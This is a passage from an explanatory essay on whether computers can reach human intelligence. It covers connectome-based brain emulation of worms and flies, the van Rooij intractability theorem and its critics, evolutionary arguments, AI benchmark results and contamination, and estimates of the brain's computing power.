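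How much this matters depends on what people want from the machine. If they want it to design a drug or prove a theorem, they need only its abilities. But someone who hopes to live on as a copy of their own brain needs the copy to have experiences. If Lerchner is right, a copy that is only a program would have none, even though it would talk just like them.

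## Can a brain be copied into a computer?

Brain emulation is the most direct test of the computational view, because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Chalmers's emulation argument relies on people eventually emulating a human brain. So far nobody has managed it for any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons.

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to give the right outputs, from an emulation, which gives them through the same internal processes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation of that person. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the person's brain would contain the memory, unless the person had forgotten it.

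### Recording, mapping and running

To copy an animal's brain, researchers first record its activity while the animal is alive. They usually give its neurons a protein that glows when they are active, and film the brain through a microscope. The recordings help show how quickly and how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs. Most of these films have only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually at the same time.

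The next task, mapping the wiring, destroys the brain. Researchers harden it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as joining two neurons or splitting one. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows how many synapses connect any two neurons, but little about the chemistry that determines how strong each synapse is.

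Finally, researchers describe each neuron with equations. The connectome determines which equations feed into which, and the recordings help set the equations' unknown values. The model also needs a body, simulated or robotic, because an animal's movements change what it senses next. Researchers can then check whether the model's activity matches recordings they didn't use to build it, and whether the body behaves like the animal.

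### How much detail is enough?

A model can treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, as a branching structure with many compartments, or as a collection of molecules. It can also include or leave out hormones, non-neuronal cells, and gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues propose that, to count as an emulation, a model needs at least a complete and verified connectome, neurons with several compartments, many cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. No existing model has all of these, and a model that did could still be inaccurate.

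Nobody knows whether this list is too long or too short. Researchers could find out by removing features from a working model one at a time and seeing when its behaviour goes wrong. If a model doesn't work, it is hard to tell whether it lacks a necessary feature or some of its settings are wrong. Even a model that fits the recordings may have the wrong settings, because different settings can produce almost the same activity. Similarly, some of Lappalainen and colleagues' networks detected motion well without matching the fly.

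### The worm

In 1986 John White and colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. The project took 15 years. Computers of the time couldn't do the work, so the team traced neurons on printed images with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, and pieced the map together from five worms.

This map does not by itself predict how signals spread. In 2023, Randi and colleagues tested this on 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by activating neurons with light and recording how others responded. Signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested. One reason is that the worm's neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can reach cells not connected to the releasing neuron by a synapse. The worm's genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, and according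 to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm accounts for them.

A wiring diagram is not enough to copy a worm. Neuropeptides and dopamine also carry signals between neurons, and a model could include these signals if researchers knew which neurons release the chemicals and which respond to them. The diagram's limits are therefore not evidence against the view that the brain is a computation.

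Existing worm models do fairly little. OpenWorm, begun in 2011, can produce basic crawling, but its simulated neurons drive the body without receiving feedback from it. BAAIWorm (2024) includes that feedback and moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, and its builders adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

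Critics of brain emulation often note that researchers have had the worm's wiring for decades and still can't emulate it. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, replies that worms are unusually hard to record from. A crawling worm twists into loops and swings its head so fast that software loses track of the neurons. The best recordings capture about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one moving freely. This explains the delay well, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on even the smallest brain.

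### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 of them, with over 50 million synapses taken from a connectome. Each neuron in the model has a voltage that rises with excitatory input, leaks away over time, and triggers a spike when it gets high enough. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, who later reused the model's settings, give its equations as

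τ_m dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τ_s dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. The constants τ_m (20 milliseconds) and τ_s (5 milliseconds) set how fast the voltage and the input fade. When a spike arrives through n synapses, g rises by n × 0.275 millivolts if the connection is excitatory and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when v passes −45 millivolts, and then resets. Under these equations, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 excitatory synapses, so most neurons need many inputs close together.

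Shiu and colleagues took nearly all of these numbers from earlier research. They adjusted only the synapse strength, which they set to 0.275 for every synapse in the model. They chose this value so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then used the model to predict which other neurons take part in feeding, and in grooming the antennae. They tested the predictions on real flies by recording neurons, silencing neurons that were necessary for a behaviour in the model, and activating neurons with light to see whether the behaviour followed. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct. One new finding was that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

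This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that a lot of the information about these behaviours is in the wiring. But feeding and antennal grooming are close to reflexes. The model has no gap junctions, hormones or learning, and its neurons are silent until someone activates them, so we can't assume it would do as well at courtship or at remembering where food was.

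### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly controlled by Shiu's model. The fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Whatever the virtual body tastes or touches activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
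2. The model works out the resulting activity of about 140,000 neurons.
3. Software reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands, such as to turn or to walk faster.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses.

The brain model sends commands to separate controllers, which move the legs. These controllers learned to walk by imitating real flies. Two types of neuron steer, another sets the forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding, whereas a real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. That is a reasonable way to predict the fly's path, but the lifelike walk in the video comes from the controllers, not the connectome.

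The team also decided by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect movement. The fly has a visual system, based on the model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does. Eon cautions that the result doesn't prove structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does. It expects a wider range of behaviour to also require learning, more detailed connections to the body, and more recordings.

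### Is the brain model doing the work?

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after Eon announced it had "uploaded" a fly brain, another group connected a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly's body. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans* and trained a second network to translate its activity into the fly's movements. The virtual fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. Realistic behaviour is therefore not evidence that a brain model is correct if there is enough training between the brain and the body. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds a fly's connectome into the controller of its body and then trains that controller.

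Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by not training any part of their model. They used a newer connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and kept Shiu's settings for all 172,433 units. Two fixed rules linked the network to a virtual body. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources. For comparison, the researchers rewired the network so that every neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners.

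| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 95% |
| Rewired network | 18% |
| Without the mushroom body, a region for smell and learning | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Original leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The large gap between the first two rows shows that the particular wiring matters, but the network contributes less than the table suggests. The researchers wrote a rule that chooses which way to turn by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right. The network mainly supplies one number, which sets how strongly the fly approaches or avoids the smell. When the researchers set this number by hand in a smaller arena, flies without a mushroom body went from finding none of three sources to finding all of them. Minnick and colleagues accept they haven't shown that the connectome computes the turn.

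The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose function in real flies is known, and set the criteria for success in advance. Seven passed, but two of those, both for steering, would turn the virtual body the wrong way. This is because a real steering neuron works partly by reducing ongoing activity, and the simulated network is silent at rest. Another pathway failed because the neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump acts partly through gap junctions, which the connectome doesn't show. That pathway worked once the researchers added the missing link by hand.

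The simulated sense of smell was less accurate. Any odour activated 68% of the cells that should identify it, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. The researchers got a realistic response only by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. The virtual flies could then learn to avoid a particular odour paired with a punishment signal. These failures are useful because several point to a specific missing detail, and researchers can add such details one at a time and repeat the tests.

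### New maps in 2026

Minnick and colleagues used a connectome of an adult female fly, published in *Nature* in June 2026. Earlier maps left out how the brain connects to the rest of the body. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neurobiologist Rachel Wilson compares them to "a brain in a vat". In the new map, most neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. The brain's connections to these local loops are weaker, so it may act more as a supervisor. A copy of a fly's brain without its nerve cord would therefore leave out much of what controls the fly's behaviour.

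In September researchers released a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the map as the result of a decade-long partnership. It also announces a preliminary dataset that combines brain-wide activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish. The dataset may be more useful for emulation than another wiring map, because researchers can compare each neuron's activity with its connections. Researchers cannot yet map a whole human brain.

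### From flies to people

A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, roughly 500 and 600,000 times as many as a fly. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that the price per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human to bring the cost of each map down to about a billion dollars. Mouse neurons are larger and more complex than a fly's, and checking the tracing of each one now costs about $1,000 alone.

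Much of that expense may disappear soon, because a new AI tracing tool from Google reduces the human checking by a factor of about 80. Schons gives these estimates for the first convincing emulations:

| Animal | Neurons | Cost | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish or fruit fly | 100,000 to 140,000 | About $100 million | Three to eight years from 2026 |
| Mouse | 70 million | About $1 billion | 2030s |
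| Human | 86 billion | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic and conditional on success with a smaller brain. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. He expects the whole emulation to cost less than that, so he seems to assume that equipment will become much cheaper. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, gave similar dates in May 2026, but one of its scientists co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation*, so its estimate is not independent.

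The main obstacle is a lack of data, not of computing power. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times more than a worm has, but there is still no good emulation of a worm. Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The result was not a copy of a brain, because the researchers had to guess the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show a single neuron. They also gave each neuron only a fraction of its real number of synapses.

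Hardware does matter at the human scale, mostly because moving data between chips is difficult. Storage would also be a problem, since images of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would take 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. But faster chips wouldn't fix the lack of measurements. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million neurons, all near the brain's surface, because light scatters in deeper tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future.

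Researchers would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules. They could learn to do this in flies and zebrafish, where they can measure both structure and activity, and then apply the method to mammals. Schons thinks this approach is promising but speculative. He also doubts that AI will speed up the whole process dramatically, because so much of it is handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions.

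### What would success or failure show?

A worm emulation would show that a computer can reproduce a whole nervous system if it behaved like a real worm in situations its builders hadn't used to adjust it, and if its neurons responded as real ones do when others are switched on or off. This wouldn't by itself show that nervous systems compute, since computers can also model things that don't compute.

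We would learn more from seeing which details the builders could leave out. If the emulation still worked after they reduced each neuron to a simple rule and each chemical to the signal it carries, that would be good evidence that the worm's behaviour doesn't depend on its material in any other way, as we would expect if the computational view is right. If the emulation worked only with every molecule included, it would support the physical Church–Turing principle more than the computational view, and the same method would need far too much computing power for a human brain.

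A failed worm emulation is weak evidence against the computational view at present, because the models lack so much data. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would allow a fairer test. If a model included all of those responses, and the neuropeptides as well, but still didn't behave like a worm, defenders of the computational view would have to explain the failure. They could blame measurement errors at first, but that explanation would become less convincing with each careful attempt that failed.

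A fly would be a harder test than a worm because it learns, courts and flies, and a mouse would be harder still. Success with a mouse would show that the approach works for a mammal's brain, and that researchers can infer what neurons do without recording all of them. Failure with a mouse, after success with a fly, could mean only that this inference doesn't work. That would be a serious problem for anyone planning to emulate a human brain, but weak evidence about whether brains compute.

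A successful human emulation would prove that a machine can have human abilities, even if nobody understood how the emulated brain produced them. Schons expects the first one to combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any particular person, and people would still disagree about whether it had experiences. If nobody ever builds a human emulation, the reason may be cost or the limits of microscopes, and machines might still match human intelligence by running some other computation.

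## Can machines reach human intelligence without a theory of the brain?

Engineers built today's most capable AI systems without copying a brain or working out how brains think. They trained artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of data, much of it text written by people. If this method can reach human intelligence, engineers won't need to emulate a brain, which nobody has yet done even for a worm.

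In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious argument that machines can't reach human intelligence without a theory of the brain. Unlike many critics of AI, they accept that human cognition may be a computation, and that a machine could therefore have it in principle. But they say they have proved that building such a machine by learning from human data is intractable.

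### Dr. Ingenia's task

A task is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n². When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30. A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish n² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for 2^n steps.

Van Rooij and colleagues define a problem they call AI-by-Learning. An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw samples of human behaviour at will. Each sample pairs a description of a situation with something a person did in it, and the longest description has length n. From these samples, Ingenia has to find a program, below some maximum size, that behaves like a person in new situations.

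They make it easy for Ingenia in several ways. The data contain no errors, Ingenia can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The program, A, also has to clear only a very low bar:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones a person might show in s. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, so that chance is 1%. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n, the program needs to behave like a person only 2% of the time. Ingenia's method may even fail on most attempts, as long as its success rate doesn't shrink too fast either.

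The "Ingenia theorem" states that no tractable method can do even this. The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which consists of strings of 0s and 1s that each carry a label, 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. It sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. (Like nearly all results of this kind, this relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.) The proof then runs as follows:

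1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. We take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treat the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and run Ingenia's method on samples of them.
3. We test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat this many times, and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly have found one that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, it can't have found one. So the test results reveal which case we are in.
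5. We would then have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara showed to be impossible. So Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is not inevitable, and that anything engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it properly. They also apply this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building the abilities separately wouldn't help, because engineers who could do that and then combine them quickly would have solved the intractable problem.

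### Data that no person produced

The weak point is step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the strings and labels in that step have nothing to do with people. The proof works only if Ingenia's method must succeed on any data that a fast program could generate. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured source of data, and a method could learn it well while failing on Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every pattern, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

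Guerzhoy compares this to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. No known method is fast for every formula, but the problem is easy when the formula is a list of conditions with at most two parts each. We therefore can't call a particular formula hard just because the general problem is.

He also shows that the same argument would rule out things machines can learn. It uses no facts about people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, and conclude that no machine can learn to label them. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network that did this well. In case ImageNet seems a lucky exception, Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would imply that no machine can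 learn to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than medium grey.

Van Rooij and colleagues had presented their result as a lower bound, arguing that real engineers have worse data than Ingenia and so face an even harder task. That doesn't follow, because Ingenia's task is harder in one respect. Her method has to work on data from every possible source, while theirs only has to work on data from people. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues consider it significant that they allow only data a fast program could generate, but he replies that this still includes strings of gibberish no human would produce.

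The proof might be repairable. People can follow complicated procedures with pencil and paper, including encryption methods whose results look random to anyone without the key. If the data contained only such results, no method could learn to predict them. Guerzhoy answers that real data would often include the intermediate steps, which makes learning easier, and that code for most such procedures already exists and could be in the training data. Repairing the proof would also require defining "human-like" mathematically, which nobody has done.

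A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. The 2012 network was designed to detect the same small features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. Children learn to behave like people within a couple of decades, so their brains have a bias that suits human behaviour as a whole, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anyone will find one. A theory of the brain would help engineers if it described the brain's bias.

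Applying the theorem to real machines raises two more problems. It counts a behaviour as a success only if a person might have shown it, so a chess program that always found moves no human would think of would fail. Even a correct proof would therefore be about imitating people, and a machine can match human abilities without doing that. The standard is also so low that current systems seem to meet it. Nearly every random string of letters is gibberish, so a chatbot that answers questions in relevant sentences does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues deny that existing systems meet their standard, and argue that errors must accumulate as situations get more complex. But the theorem doesn't specify how complex a situation has to be before this happens, and people might not be able to handle situations that complex either.

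Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* without addressing his objection. They also rely on a related 2021 result by Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij about inferring a system's cognitive processes from its behaviour, which they take to show that finding theories of cognition is intractable too. If so, a theory of the brain is no easier to reach by a guaranteed method than a machine that learns. Scientists do sometimes find theories, and van Rooij and colleagues think they do so slowly, with no procedure that ensures success. Engineers could succeed in the same way. Van Rooij and colleagues would still be right that success is not inevitable, because such a search might fail.

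Programs often do well in practice on problems that are intractable in general. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI now provides most of the benefits people once expected from a fast method for solving all such problems, while encryption remains unbroken.

### Evolution found it once

Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of the brain or any foresight. Chalmers and others take this as a sign that engineers can do it too. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses it against claims of intractability in general. He argues that if producing creatures with human language were intractable, then either the usual assumption about hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt the assumption. But evolution may have solved an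 easy case of an intractable problem, since intractability describes how the work grows across a whole family of problems, and evolution had to solve only one of them.

Guerzhoy mentions that an unlikely event could also have a less strange explanation, a selection effect. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* examines this effect in detail. Suppose the universe contains 10^22 planets suitable for life. If intelligence evolves on one in a thousand of them, there are 10^19 planets with observers. If it evolves on one in 10^20, there are only 100. In both cases, every observer who looks into the history of their own planet finds that intelligence evolved there. So we can't infer from its evolution on Earth whether it was easy or a freak accident.

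Some philosophers disagree. They think we should favour theories on which more observers exist, roughly because we would then have been more likely to exist. By that rule, our existence is good evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But the rule would also have us favour almost any theory that implies a huge population, however poor the other evidence for it, so many philosophers reject it.

Human intelligence exists, so it is physically possible, however rare it may be. The selection effect doesn't change that, but it weakens the inference that a search for intelligence will succeed in a reasonable time. To support that inference, we need evidence that observers wouldn't inevitably see.

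Other animals provide some evidence of how readily evolution produces intelligence. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but intelligence need not have evolved in other lineages on their planet. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses can solve puzzles and learn from experience. Crows, also distant relatives of ours, make and use tools. Evolution therefore seems to have produced a fair degree of intelligence several times, starting from simple nervous systems.

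The timing of human evolution also suggests that at most one extremely unlikely step occurred after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Suppose two steps were so unlikely that each would normally take far longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. If both happened anyway, we would expect them to be about a third of that period apart, on average. The period lasts roughly five billion years, so the expected gap is more than one and a half billion. The separation from chimpanzees was only six or seven million years ago, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both steps had happened since then.

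So the path from a simple nervous system to a crow probably didn't need extraordinary luck. We know less about the path from there to people, because only one species has developed science. The origin of life might have been a fluke too, but engineers don't have to repeat it.

Even if evolution produced human intelligence without special luck, the process took an enormous number of animals and hundreds of millions of years. Nobody can rerun a search on that scale, so engineers need a much shorter one. The best evidence of whether they have found one is what their machines can do.

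### What trained systems can do in late 2026

Research on brains and behaviour influenced current AI systems, but nobody derived them from an account of how people think. Their networks descend from McCulloch and Pitts's simplified neurons, and psychology helped inspire the way they learn from rewards. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo says that AI research and cognitive science have diverged, and that AI didn't quite keep up its close connections to cognitive science during its explosive growth over the last ten years.

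In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, one of the more demanding tests of these systems. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score it listed for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By that measure, a machine that was not modelled on a human brain can now do about two in five of these jobs as well as a professional, but falls short on the rest.

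Forecasting is another useful test because the answers don't exist yet when the questions come out. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points. Political and economic events are the kind of open-ended, changing process that Landgrebe and Smith think no program can handle. Nobody predicts such events very well, but the programs now predict them about as well as skilled people.

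The systems are less reliable on easy questions than these results might suggest. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, consists of 544 questions that are simple for people and resemble ones that some AI model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average for these five fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

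The difference between succeeding once and succeeding consistently matters a lot for long tasks. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete five steps without a mistake 86% of the time, but fifty steps only 22% of the time (0.97^50 ≈ 0.22). It can do better if it notices and corrects its errors, as people do. One argument for the exam is that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do, which hides how badly it sometimes does.

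This partly supports van Rooij and colleagues, who predicted that stricter tests would expose failures. But they also predicted that no system would come anywhere near human behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with an average score of 86% on the stricter test.

### What do the benchmarks measure?

Landgrebe and Smith think that benchmark results are weak evidence of intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the leading systems scored close to 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which strongly suggests that those solutions had been in their training data,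 a problem called contamination. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer set designed to limit contamination, leading models at first scored only about 23%, though the problems were also longer and harder.

Leaked solutions raise a model's score, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. The audit therefore shows that SWE-bench Verified had become a poor measure of programming ability, but not whether the models were better or worse programmers than their scores suggested. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe language models in programming as "very effective and efficient if their output is carefully reviewed".

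Researchers have reported similar problems with other evaluations. When they hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess them, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in the models' training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination. Language models that grade other models' answers tend to give higher scores to long answers and answers with citations, whether or not they are right. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The best of many results usually overstates a model's ability, because it is partly due to luck.

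All this follows from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Companies have a strong incentive to train their models for the tests that customers read about.

Contamination can't explain the forecasting scores because, as with the Riemann proof, there was no answer yet to leak. Goodhart's law does apply to the Remote Labor Index, because companies can train their systems on similar projects. But if a system trained for freelance work then does it as well as a professional, the client still gets a usable result. Goodhart's law is a more serious concern for exams, which are useful only as a sign of other abilities.

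People also disagree about what accurate scores would show. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that AI has already reached human-level general intelligence. In their view, this requires competence across many areas, but not perfection or a human way of thinking. No person is good at everything, and we consider people intelligent even though they fall for optical illusions. Today's systems can also pass a version of Turing's imitation game. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time.

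A system can pass a five-minute chat test without being able to hold down a job. The freelance projects, on the other hand, come from so many trades that no single person could do 41% of them to a professional standard. Current systems have a wider range of skills than any individual, but they can't do everything that people can do between them, and they make mistakes that almost no adult would make. Whether they are at "human level" depends mostly on whether we compare them with one person or with all people, and on how much weight we give to their worst answers. If the goal is to match everything human intelligence can do, machines haven't reached it yet.

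### Would a theory of the brain help?

Engineers built today's AI systems without a theory of the brain, but they might need one to reach human intelligence. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* reports a February 2026 interview in which the physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi said that AI systems know less about the physical world than a mouse does, and that "we need to understand the brain." Language developed recently in evolutionary terms, and Parisi thinks AI has reproduced it without the much older abilities that underlie it.

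The visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam* fit this view fairly well, as does the amount of data the systems need. A child hears about 100 million words by the early teens, while a large language model trains on trillions. Brains evidently have a better inductive bias for learning language, and nobody knows how to describe it.

But engineers can sometimes fix a machine's weakness without brain research, even when brains don't share that weakness. They have removed many earlier weaknesses with more data, better training and outside tools such as calculators. If these methods keep making visual mistakes rarer, Parisi's advice will prove unnecessary for building capable machines. His diagnosis will look much more plausible if the mistakes persist over several more generations of models while scores on text keep rising.

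People who test machines for human-like intelligence may need a theory more than people who build them. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends that test designers first set out what the ability being tested is, what parts it has, and how performance should change when the task gets harder or resources get scarcer. Otherwise a benchmark is just a collection of tasks that seem related. A theory matters most for testing the claim that a machine thinks as people do. Giving a machine and a person the same job is usually enough to find out whether the machine can do it as well.

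Van Rooij and colleagues also criticize "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain how minds work. This criticism holds despite the problems with their theorem. Even a machine that matched people at everything might use a different algorithm, as the two odd-or-even machines do, so neuroscientists would still have to find out which computation, if any, the brain performs.

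## Does the computational view say when it will happen?

If the brain is a computation, it was already one in 1650, so this fact can't tell us whether machines will match it in 2027 or in 2300. To get a date, we need to know at least three more things: how much computing the brain does, how much it takes to find a program that is as good, and how fast computers and methods are improving. Neuroscience can help with the first. The other two depend mostly on engineering and money. (Dates for copying a brain, like Schons's late 2040s for a human emulation, depend on how quickly people can map one.)

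### How much computing does a brain do?

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) would be enough, with the right software, to do any cognitive task the human brain can. He did not try to find the minimum. He compares the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge like it but not whether a cleverer design would need fewer.

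He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals between brain cells. On this approach, a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to others. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each:

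- low end: 10^13 signals/s × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- high end: 10^15 signals/s × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

A model of the brain also has to compute whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of about 10^11 neurons, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, and hormones and other slower signals add little. These signals may matter a great deal to what the brain does, but they take few operations to model because they are slow.

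He also considered three other methods:

| Method | How it works | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count the signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional (retina, simple) | Scale up from a program that detects edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional (retina, detailed) | Scale up from neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Scale up from a network that classifies images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
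| Limit | Ask how many operations physics allows on the brain's 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Compare how fast brains and computers move information around | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The two retina estimates differ so much because they are based on different accounts of what the retina does. The low one comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion. The retina also does other things, such as anticipating movement and adapting to the light. The networks behind the high estimate capture more of this behaviour, but they may use more computation than necessary.

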